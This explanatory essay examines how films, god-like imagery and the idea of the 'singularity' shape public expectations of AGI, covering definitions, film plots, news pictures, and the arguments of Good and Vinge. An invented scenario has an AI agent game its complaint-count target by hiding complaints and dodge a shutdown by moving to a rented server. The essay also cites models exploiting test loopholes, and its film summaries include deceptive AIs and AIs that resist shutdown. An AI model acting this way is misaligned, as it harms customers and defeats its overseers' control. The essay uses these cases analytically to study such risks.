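# How films, god-like images and the word "singularity" shape expectations of advanced AI

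## What are AGI and superintelligence, and why does it matter how people picture them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition used, and nobody has demonstrated superintelligence. Many people know both mainly through films in which the machine has a face or a metal skeleton, comparisons with a god, and talk of "the singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by superhuman intelligence, breaks with all earlier experience. Each of these portrayals comes with beliefs about what such a machine would be like and what it would do, which people may hold with or without good reason.

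### What the terms cover

A language model is a program that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the model learns from examples. Nobody writes down the rules it follows. When it makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its artificial "neurons", and its output improves over many adjustments.

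An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as opening files, sending messages, running code or paying for server time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to.

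An agent of this kind has no body. AI that does have one, such as a robot, is called embodied. Robotics is only one of the six types of general-purpose AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, alongside language systems, image generators, video generators, predictors of biological molecules and agents. Anthropomorphism means attributing human form, feelings or motives to something that is not human, and people can do that to a chat program as easily as to a robot.

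AGI is the hardest of these terms to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight rival definitions. (Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and the researchers checked it.) The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Other definitions ask whether a system could automate AI research, or whether it would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In one survey of AI researchers that the report cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to put the machines to work.

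*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace the argument over what AGI means with a measurement. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and each counts for a tenth of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both models are old by now, so the scores matter less than the test's design. The test leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors", so a machine could score 100 percent without ever having moved anything.

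Better tests may not settle whether a system counts as AGI. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). The same paper says that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate definitions fitted to their own plans and account of the risks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and others have suggested that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI. She may be right under some definition, but Anthropic sells one of the models in question.

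The features these definitions leave out matter more to how people picture the machines than the level of ability they require. One of the eight definitions in the RAND list requires a system that forms and pursues its own goals, and a definition based on "most human professions" presumably includes some manual work. But none of them requires a face, a single unified mind, a wish to rule or a sudden arrival, and neither does the definition of superintelligence above, so people who expect those features got the idea from somewhere else.

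### Imagining, expecting and wanting

An image can change what a person is able to imagine, what she thinks likely, and what she wants done. These effects are easy to confuse with one another.

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguish imagination, which is what people can envision, from expectation, which is what they think will probably happen. They asked 60 university students in Budapest to describe a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely each was, and asked separately what they expected. The two sets of answers differed, and most students who could describe a war against robots did not expect one.

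How people picture advanced AI, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and what they want done can vary separately. Someone might picture a robot uprising in detail, give it almost no chance, and care only about strict rules for facial recognition. Someone else might have no definite picture, think a catastrophe fairly likely, and want the whole industry stopped. Evidence about one of the three is therefore weak evidence about the others. A film might give people a vocabulary for talking about AI without changing their fears, or raise their fears without changing what they ask of a government.

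Vicsek and Pinter suggest, on theoretical grounds, that people who lack a detailed picture of a good future with AI will find it harder to debate that future or work towards it. This may well be true, but their interviews recorded what students could describe and did not track how the students later voted or acted.

### How shared expectations act on money, rules and research

When investors, officials and researchers share a mental picture, it can have far more effect than one person's would, even if it is wrong. A branch of sociology studies how this happens. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe its approach as a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future". They ask how people use a forecast now to gather resources, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty, rather than whether it will come true.

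Expectations shape a technology most clearly when it has no product yet. Investors have no sales to inspect, students choosing a speciality have no job market to look up, and regulators have no accidents to study, so they all have to rely on the technology's promise. If enough of them act on it, the field gets money, staff and official attention, which may help the promise come true. Harro van Lente, on whose work Brown and Michael draw, holds that technological promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". Fears can also shape a technology. According to Vicsek and Pinter's summary of this literature, expectations can produce caution and demands for regulation, and so change a technology's course.

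Forecasts can help bring about what they predict, as happened with computer chips. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then took it as the baseline for its planning, and each firm knew it would lose ground to competitors if it didn't keep pace. Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think that AGI forecasts may act similarly. Optimistic ones might attract funding and talent and signal urgency to regulators, while pessimistic ones might reduce investment or make people complacent. They do not measure any of these effects for AI. The comparison is also imperfect because AGI has eight definitions, while chip makers had a quantity that everyone could count.

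A shared expectation can still fail to come true. Brown and Michael warn against confusing a picture of the future with the events themselves, and remark that the past is "littered with failed futures". They studied the transplanting of animal organs into humans, a field whose promise shifted considerably over two decades. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars that formed in 2002 to study such promises, observes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual outcome. A popular image of AI may therefore influence how a lot of money is spent without accurately predicting the results.

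In *Containing the Atom* (2009), Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim extended the idea from markets to states. They introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for the visions of social life that a nation builds into its scientific and technological projects, and compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and needed "containment", while the leading vision in South Korea was "atoms for development". Although their reactors relied on the same physics, the two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement. Jasanoff and Kim attribute this difference to the two visions. In a passage that Nerlich (2015) quotes, they write that such visions can influence technological design and "channel public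 expenditures".

Jasanoff later widened the concept to companies, professions and social movements. Her 2015 definition, reproduced by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) in *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 papers, describes imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". By that definition *The Terminator* is not an imaginary, because it belongs to no institution and hardly anyone desires the future it shows. The Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, in *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, likewise separates imaginaries from media coverage, because imaginaries often go together with active exercises of state power. A film's image would count only if a government or company took it up, for example in a budget or a law. The American nuclear case suggests how a frightening image might become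 part of an imaginary, since the fear of a runaway technology there became part of a vision in which the state keeps everyone safe.

The nuclear comparison covers two countries that differed in much besides their visions, and according to the theory, technologies and visions shape each other. This makes it hard to tell how much the visions did on their own. The theory gives good reason to look for the influence of images on AI policy, and some idea of where to look, but the size of that influence has to be studied separately.

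### Three images and what they imply

People often picture advanced AI as a humanlike machine, a god or a single sudden event. Anyone who adopts one of these images also takes on beliefs about whether AI has a body, whether it is a single entity, and what its motives, power and speed are, usually without noticing.

| | Humanlike machine | God | Single sudden event |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Body** | One body in one place, often with a face | None, or present everywhere | Left open |
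| **Unity** | An individual, or an army of them | One mind | Usually one system that gets there first |
| **Motive** | Human ones: resentment, ambition, love, fear of death | A will that people cannot follow | None needed |
| **Power** | Strength and weapons, which people can fight | Without limit | Enough to end the old order at once |
| **Speed** | The pace of a chase or a war | Immediate | Hours or days, with a clear before and after |

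The images contradict each other. Something that stands in a doorway cannot also be everywhere, and an enemy that people can shoot is not all-powerful. People still mix the images, and may fear a god with the temper of a jealous man. The third image shows only the fast end of a wide range of possible speeds. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast only if it takes minutes to days.

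### One scenario, told three times

An invented case makes the additions easier to see. An online retailer gives an AI agent the job of keeping the number of open customer complaints as low as possible. The agent can read the complaints inbox, edit the company's web forms, send messages and rent server time. For some weeks it answers customers and pays refunds. Then it finds an easier method, which is to stop complaints from being registered, so that they never count as open. It changes a mail filter to send long messages to a folder nobody reads, and adds a compulsory field to the complaints form that most phones fail to display. When an engineer schedules a maintenance shutdown of its server, the agent moves its work to a rented machine abroad and charges the company's account, because the count would rise if it stopped running. The manager's chart shows few open complaints, but eleven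 weeks later the company discovers that several hundred of the lost messages were about a phone charger that catches fire.

The agent has a badly chosen target and ordinary permissions on ordinary networks. It has no malice and doesn't need exceptional intelligence. One part of this scenario resembles documented behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, reports that it has become more common for models to find loopholes in the tests people set them. The report uses "loss of control" only for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The retailer's case does not meet that definition, because somebody can still close the account.

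A second version of the story has a robot that stands in the mail room and tears up letters. When the engineer reaches for its switch, it catches him by the wrist. The outline is the same, but the listener has picked up several new beliefs. The danger is now in one place, where a guard could see it. The harm is violent, whereas in the first telling it came from a mail filter and a faulty charger. The robot seems to resist because it wants to live or dislikes the engineer, although the agent in the first telling moved its work only because stopping would have raised a number. Someone who reasons from the robot version may decide that the risk can wait until robots are good enough to fight, or that a switch on the wall will deal with it. The first telling supports neither conclusion, because the harm required no fighting and the work had already moved to another machine.

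Telling the story with a god changes it in the other direction. A vast intelligence decides to end all complaints. It hears every call and knows what the engineer will do before he decides. It makes no mistakes, all its actions follow one plan, and no permissions limit it. The original agent had only the access the company had given it, and a spending limit or a second person reading the filters might have stopped it in the first week. Against a god, such measures seem childish, and the listener can only despair or worship. He may even wonder whether the machine has some higher reason for silencing the customers, when in fact it is silencing them to keep a counter low.

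The added beliefs could still be true. Some AI systems do control robots, and a superintelligence, if anyone built one, might have powers that make spending limits useless. But each of these claims would need its own evidence. The plain version is also made up, and its assumptions need evidence too. It assumes that an agent would keep pursuing a bad target and that nobody would look at the unread folder for eleven weeks, and a sceptic could fairly ask how often either happens.

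## How have films and news pictures portrayed intelligent machines?

Robots have turned on people in plays and films since at least *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers rebel against their makers. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in this play. Since then, writers and directors have imagined different kinds of machines and given them different reasons for acting, with more variety in those reasons than most people remember. News editors have mainly borrowed the robot's appearance from these stories.

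### Workers who rebel, or seem to

An island factory makes Čapek's robots from an artificial living substance, not metal, and sells them as cheap labour. According to Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021), Čapek insisted in a later letter that he had imagined biological machines. At first the robots want nothing. Then the factory director's wife persuades a scientist to make some of them more human, hoping that robots who understand people won't hate them. The change has the opposite effect, because the altered robots can now resent taking orders from weaker creatures. Their leader, Radius, wants to be a master over others. The robots kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

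In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), human workers revolt, and the robot that incites them follows orders and has no aims of its own. The ruler of a city orders an inventor to give his robot the face of Maria, a young woman the workers trust, so that it can discredit her. The inventor has his own grudge against the ruler and uses the robot to ruin him. Disguised as Maria, it urges the workers to smash the machines, which floods their own homes.

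### Computers in command

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship. Its nearest thing to a face is a red camera lens. HAL reports a fault in a component, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong with it and discuss disconnecting the computer. HAL reads their lips, then kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation. It tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to put at risk, and that it knows he planned to disconnect it, so a viewer can take its motive as loyalty to the mission, self-preservation or both. The film never explains the false report. In the sequel, *2010* (1984), the explanation is that officials had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, and it could not reconcile lying with its basic task of handling information accurately.

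*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is closer to the example of the retailer's agent with its complaint counter. The American government gives a sealed computer control of its nuclear missiles so that no frightened or angry person can start a war. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it, and when the two governments cut the link, both machines launch missiles. Colossus then takes charge of humanity, has people who plot against it killed, and promises an end to war, famine and disease. Colossus pursues the peace its builders asked for, but they had not specified what it could do to people to achieve it.

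Skynet, the enemy in *The Terminator* (1984), is also a defence computer, and the films give two slightly different accounts of why it attacks. In the first, a soldier from the future says that the new network became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet takes over strategic defence, learns very fast and becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It responds by firing missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Neither account gives hatred as a motive, and the second is close to self-defence. The robot with the metal skeleton is one of Skynet's soldiers, and Skynet itself is hardly ever on screen. Most of the people who die in the story are killed in the nuclear war that Skynet starts, before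 any such robot appears.

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have won a war against humanity, and nobody in the film knows who struck first. People darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines now grow humans for energy and keep their minds occupied with a simulation of the year 1999. The machines want to keep running, but Agent Smith, a program that looks like a man in a suit and polices the simulation, has a more personal motive. He confesses to a prisoner that he hates the simulation and wants to get out.

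### Companions and seducers

In *Her* (2013), a lonely man buys Samantha, an operating system with a warm voice and no body, and they fall in love. She wants to learn and grow, and she outgrows him. Late in the film she admits that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same moment and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards all the operating systems leave together for somewhere people cannot follow, having hurt people emotionally but not physically.

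Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), has a woman's face and a partly transparent body, and lives locked in the house of the man who built her. He invites a young programmer to judge whether she is conscious, but he is really testing whether she can use the visitor to escape. She has good reason to, since her maker plans to wipe her memory and build a better model. She escapes, killing her maker and leaving the programmer locked inside. The film can be read as a warning about deceptive AI or as the story of a prisoner. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, objects to the set-up because it leaves the verdict on a female robot's mind to a man whom her maker chose because he would be attracted to her.

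### Films since 2023

Recent films still use all the older types. This selection shows the range of those films, but not how common each type is.

| Film | What the machine is | What it wants | Why it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M3GAN* (in American cinemas from January 2023) | A lifelike doll for an orphaned girl | To protect the girl | Its designer told it to protect her from physical and emotional harm, with no proper limits |
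| *The Creator* (2023) | Humanlike robots who live among people in Asia | To live in peace | The United States hunts them over a nuclear explosion that they say was a human error |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | The Entity, a program that has spread through the world's networks | Control of information, then of all nuclear weapons | Its own survival; the films offer little more |
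| *The Wild Robot* (2024) | A household robot stranded on an island | To complete a task, then to raise a gosling | Its programming at first, attachment later |
| *Companion* (2025) | A robot girlfriend who believes she is human | To get away from her owner | He altered her settings to use her in a killing |
| *Mercy* (2026) | A program that judges murder cases, with an actress's face | To reach a verdict in ninety minutes | That is its job |

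The Entity is the only one of these without a face or body of its own. It comes nearest to AI as software on ordinary networks, and the filmmakers had to work around that by giving it a human agent, Gabriel, who fights the hero on its behalf, and the ability to imitate the voices of the hero's friends. *Fiction meets fact*, an academic survey of modern films and series, likewise describes humanoid robots and AI with humanlike emotions and intentions as common.

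### How common are the types?

Famous examples may mislead, because people remember the films that frightened them. *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) instead surveyed 134 films and series with a user rating above 5 out of 10 on IMDb, a low threshold, and identified 108 distinct robots or AI characters, 74 of them humanoid. Metal was visible at some point in 63 of the 74, although most real social robots have plastic shells, and 68 could deal with people at an almost human level. Screenwriters usually skip the hard part of robotics by introducing machines that can already hold a conversation and understand social situations.

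The same study found that film robots betray people less often than the famous plots suggest. Of 59 robots that served or assisted people, 49 stayed loyal to their owners. Loyal machines such as C-3PO, Baymax and the butler-like programs in superhero films are as typical of cinema as HAL, and perhaps more so.

Nearly all the titles were in English. About a third came from the five years before the study, and fewer than 6 percent from before 1980. Because the study counted robots, it also tends to leave out AI systems without bodies. For *The Matrix*, the list includes the Sentinel, a hunting machine with tentacles, but omits the intelligence that runs the simulation. Five of the six entries from the Terminator films are killing machines, and the other is Skynet. Colossus does not appear. A count of AI systems would probably show a lower proportion of humanoids, though it is hard to say how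 much lower.

Another way to sort the stories is by what people hope and fear from the machine. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two Cambridge researchers, derived such a scheme from 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, and Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, explain how it works. It has four hopes, each with a fear attached:

- **Immortality and inhumanity.** AI might cure disease and extend life, but a person who relies on it to live for ever may become more machine than human.
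- **Ease and obsolescence.** Machines take over the drudgery, and then people find that nobody needs their work. Čapek's island factory begins here.
- **Gratification and alienation.** AI becomes the perfect friend or lover, until people prefer it to each other. The hero of *Her* is well on his way.
- **Dominance and uprising.** A country or ruler gains power over others through intelligent weapons, which then turn on their owners, as Skynet does.

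Whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on whether people keep control of the machine. At one of the workshops behind the Royal Society report, a researcher presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles that also found control and its loss to be a recurring theme in films about AI.

The scheme covers many plots, but it classifies what happens to people and includes little about the machine. For example, an uprising might come from a robot army or from a program that nobody can see. The retailer's agent fits none of the four fears closely. It gains no power over the company that its managers would recognise, and nobody loses a job or a friend. The nearest match is over-reliance on machines, which the survey in *Scary Robots* placed under obsolescence.

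### Why the machine gets a body and a motive

Intelligent machines are often portrayed as human-like, partly for reasons older than film. According to the Royal Society report, people in the West have usually considered themselves the most intelligent creatures, so they start from the human form when they imagine other intelligent beings, as they did with angels and demons. They also imagine machines doing human jobs. In Homer's *Iliad*, the smith god Hephaestus's golden attendants look like young women because they do the work of servants.

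Filmmakers also have practical reasons to portray intelligent machines as humanlike characters. A film has to show something on screen, and most drama consists of human actors in conflict with each other. A robot played by an actor can enter a room, lie, hesitate and get hurt, and the audience already understands all of this. Conflict also works best with one opponent who wants something definite. If the enemy has no wishes, the hero cannot bargain with it, tempt it or find out its plan, and the writer loses many of the scenes that usually fill the middle of a film.

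The retailer's agent would be hard to film as an action story. Its decisive acts are edits to a mail filter and a web form, and the chargers overheat in the homes of people who don't know each other. There is nobody to confront at the end, and if anything is to blame, it is a badly chosen number. A good documentary-maker could make a film about this, but a studio that needs a chase in the third act would want the robot in the mail room instead.

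Financial pressures have the same effect. Studios approve films based on how earlier films performed, and the Royal Society report quotes Lana Wachowski, co-director of *The Matrix*, on the result: "Originality cannot be economically modelled." A happy future is also hard to sell because a story in which nothing goes wrong is dull.

Intelligent machines in films don't always have bodies. The Goethe-Institut's *Fantasies, power and humanity* says that science-fiction cinema in the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on supercomputers and other bodiless characters, which directors suggested with distorted voices and blinking lights. The focus shifted to cyborgs in the 1980s. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer with no ill will runs a nuclear war because it mistakes the war for a game and its job is to win games. The film works because a teenager can type messages to the computer and it answers.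 Directors who do without a body usually supply a substitute, such as HAL's lens, Samantha's voice or the robots that the central computer VIKI commands in *I, Robot* (2004).

Novelists have more freedom than film-makers, since prose can describe a mind that has no particular location. The Royal Society report's main examples of bodiless AI are all prose: E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks. The report grew out of four workshops with more than 150 experts, but its explanation of why films tend to give AI a body is an untested argument about storytelling. The argument is still convincing, and it implies that humanoid robots reflect the needs of cinema more than film-makers' beliefs about what AI will be.

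### The robot above the news story

Journalists face a similar problem, with less time and money. A language model has no appearance, so an editor who needs a picture within ten minutes searches a photo library and finds robots. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher points out that stories about language models run under photographs of robots "even though there are no robots anywhere near large language models". She does not much blame the journalists, since the libraries stock little else.

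News stories about the dangers of AI have usually been illustrated with the Terminator. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, recalls that all the early coverage of the institute's warnings included a Terminator. The Royal Society report describes the same habit in many British print and online outlets. These editors showed the film's robot soldier but left out the defence network that gave it orders, which was the part of the story that resembled an AI system on a server.

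The project Better Images of AI offers free alternatives. Its guide, Better Images of AI (2023), advises against the colour blue, descending code, the human brain, references to science fiction, white robots, white men in suits, humanlike machines, and variations on Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. A glowing brain suggests that the software thinks as a person does, while a robot implies that it has a body. Streams of code at least refer to software, though in the style of *The Matrix*. Two of the project's advisers, Chubb and Çetin (2022), add in *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* that such images can mask human agency. This seems right for the retailer, because a picture of a robot above the story of the chargers would hide the manager who chose the target and the people who granted the permissions.

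In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) argue that people imagine intelligent machines as white in colour and, the more human the machines look, as White in ethnicity. They ran two Google image searches through an anonymous browser. Some results for "artificial intelligence" were too abstract to have a race, but two showed human hands and two showed humanoid robots, and all four were white. Similar pictures appear on the covers of critical academic books about AI.

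Four pictures from one search are weak evidence, and the robots in them may be white simply because white plastic is a common material. But people evidently can see race in a robot, which partly answers that objection. In an experiment that Cave and Dihal describe, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured photographs of a small humanoid robot to match human skin tones and asked people what race it was. Between 53 and 70 percent named the race that matched the colour, and only 7 to 20 percent chose "does not apply", though the question may have prompted some people to name a race.

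Why the machines are White is harder to establish. Cave and Dihal accept that designers from mostly White surroundings may reproduce what they see as normal, but they think this explains too little. They propose that Western culture has long treated intelligence, professionalism and power as White traits, so it portrays machines with those qualities as White too. They also suggest that White robot servants let audiences imagine a life of ease with no people of colour in it. They call their method interpretive, so these explanations are best read as interpretations of the pictures.

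Efforts to replace the clichés have had limited success so far. Google DeepMind's *Visualising AI* programme pays artists for new images, and AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025) describes another project that helps people make their own from digital heritage collections. The same article reports that blue brains, white robots and "flying maths" still often accompany news about AI. Image generators may produce more of these clichés. AIxDESIGN's *Archival Images of AI Playbook* (2024) warns that AI-generated pictures of AI tend to repeat and exaggerate the old motifs, presumably because the generators learned from the same photo libraries.

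### Japan and China

The common view that the West fears robots and Japan loves them has some truth to it. British media often invoke the Terminator, while the best-known intelligent machine in Japan, according to the Royal Society report, is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Both travel back from the future, the Terminator to kill a boy's mother before he is born and Doraemon to help a boy who is bad at school. Astro Boy, the hero of a manga series that ran from 1952 to 1968, is a friendly robot child. Tetsujin-28, from 1956, is a giant robot with no will of its own, so whether it does good or harm depends on who holds its remote control. In the report's summary, Japanese fiction shows AI less often as a slave or servant and more often as a friend or tool.

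The contrast is easy to overstate, however. Japanese stories give the machine a body about as readily as Hollywood does, so they don't correct the impression that intelligent machines have bodies. They have dangerous machines too. One of Astro Boy's best-known opponents, Pluto, is a robot whose owner wants him to destroy the strongest robots in the world. In *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a program that government officials made for espionage becomes aware of itself on the network and asks for political asylum. It is neither a friend nor a tool, and it wants to merge with a cyborg police officer so that it can have offspring and die. Hollywood also has many loyal robots, including the 49 faithful servants counted by Saffari and colleagues. Their count cannot settle the comparison, because it leaves out almost all Japanese animation, which they call a huge drawback. The two traditions may differ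 less in their stories than in which character became the emblem of each.

In an ancient Chinese story from the *Liezi*, a Daoist collection, a craftsman presents King Mu of Zhou with an artificial man who sings and dances. When the figure winks at the king's concubines, the king is furious and is about to have the craftsman executed. The craftsman then takes the figure apart to show that it is made of leather, wood, glue and lacquer, and the king is delighted. A European version might well have ended with a punishment for pride, as medieval legends of talking bronze heads tended to.

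Recent Chinese cinema can closely resemble Hollywood's. In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), the space-station computer MOSS has a red camera eye and a calm voice, and refuses to help an astronaut save the Earth because it has calculated that the attempt will fail. In *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), it is revealed to have caused a series of disasters, and it concludes that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity. MOSS is a controlling computer like HAL and Colossus, and it takes its assigned goal to a monstrous conclusion. One series cannot represent a whole country's fiction, and XR Stories' *Expert views about missing AI narratives* notes that research on portrayals of AI outside English remains sparse.

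## What does the word "singularity" lead people to expect?

People who talk about "the singularity" often expect a moment after which life will be unlike anything before it. They often don't mention a body or a motive, which screenwriters usually give an intelligent machine. The word comes from mathematics and physics. Some of the writers who adopted it meant fast technological progress in general, while others meant intelligence greater than ours, which might belong to improved humans as well as to machines.

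### A remark in an obituary

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on early electronic computing. They discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

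Ulam wrote only one sentence about it. He gave no date, mentioned no machine or superhuman mind, and did not make clear which of the two men chose the word. Both would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term. Near such a point, a function keeps coming arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it never settles towards any one value or towards infinity. The two men may simply have liked the phrase, but if they had the technical sense in mind, they were describing a future that becomes impossible to predict, not one in which something grows without limit.

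### Good's explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the machine that is missing from Ulam's sentence. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one, and thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. His best-known version appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Set out in steps, with the fourth made explicit, the argument is:

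1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
5. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
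6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, since one is a definition and the other is close to a truism. Whether anyone can build such a machine is a separate question, and Good thought it only more probable than not that somebody would in the twentieth century. His definition also compares the machine with one person at a time, but large teams of specialists design modern computer chips, using expensive equipment. A machine could outdo each specialist and still fall short of what they achieve together.

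The fourth step is the most doubtful. Suppose each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of the same size. The first brings 0.9 more, those bring 0.81, and the total approaches ten. If the figure is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements. The figure might also start above one and fall below it as the easy gains run out.

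The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that gains of this kind usually get harder. Students learn the most valuable concepts first, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they practise. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, yet chips kept improving at the same steady rate because the design work had become harder too. This is good evidence about people with better tools, but weaker evidence about machines that do the design work themselves, because their owner could copy them by the thousand or run them faster.

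Researchers have disagreed about the argument as well. In an email survey published in 2017, people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences rated how likely it was to be broadly correct. Of the respondents, 29 percent thought this likely or quite likely, 21 percent put the chance at about even, and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. They answered before any of the current language models existed.

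Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had yet happened in any science, so he was not describing something infinite. He guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. He thought that if machines communicated closely enough, whether to count one or several would be "a matter of definition". He did want there to be a single machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict, but this was a political preference and none of the six steps depends on it. Good opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which was an argument for the project rather than a warning against it.

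### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to the idea of a superhuman mind. He first used the term on a panel in 1982 and then in an *Omni* magazine article in January 1983, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the article his "first in-print fling" with the subject.

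In the *Omni* article, Vinge wrote that if people would soon create minds greater than their own, a novelist could no longer work out what the coming centuries would be like. To set a story more than a hundred years ahead, he wrote, one needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Otherwise history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In 2001 he distinguished this from von Neumann's idea. Both men thought the future might become unknowable, but Vinge's fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than a human.

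A decade after the article, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counts as superhumanly intelligent.
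- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Only the first route leads to anything like HAL or Skynet. Vinge wrote that people who talk about creating superhuman beings usually imagine an AI project, and he spent much of the essay on the alternatives. He called them intelligence amplification and thought they were very likely a much easier road than pure AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. He guessed that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and office networks that their designers would treat as a "combination organism". He had hoped these routes would also be clearly safer, but concluded that he could not be sure.

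Vinge doubted that a superhuman intelligence would be a simple, unified mind. He wrote in a parenthesis that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind" with some very competent components. By "strongly" superhuman he meant a better kind of mind, not just a faster human-level one. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not reach any human insight in a thousand years. "Society of Mind" is the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for his theory that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent on its own. Vinge did not necessarily expect many separate AIs, since in Minsky's theory one person's mind is a society too. But his description is hard to reconcile with the popular image of a single will following one plan.

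Vinge expected the change to be sudden. He thought it might happen "in the blink of an eye", and that the researchers who set it off might believe they were only adjusting some parameters. The post-human era might then be a month or two away, or a day or two. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how it might never arrive. In that case, hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the design work, and people would have very powerful computers but no superhuman intelligence.

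In an email discussion five years later, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) tried to establish what Vinge was claiming. Vinge reduced it to two points, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result if technical progress continued, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than earlier advances. He said the form of the post-human world was "not at all specified or restricted". If he had to bet, his first choice would be a very sudden takeoff spread across many small systems. His second would be no singularity at all, because programmers never learned to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification and "Metaman" tied for third. In Metaman, humanity and its technology grow together into a kind of superorganism, probably with a very "gentle" takeoff.

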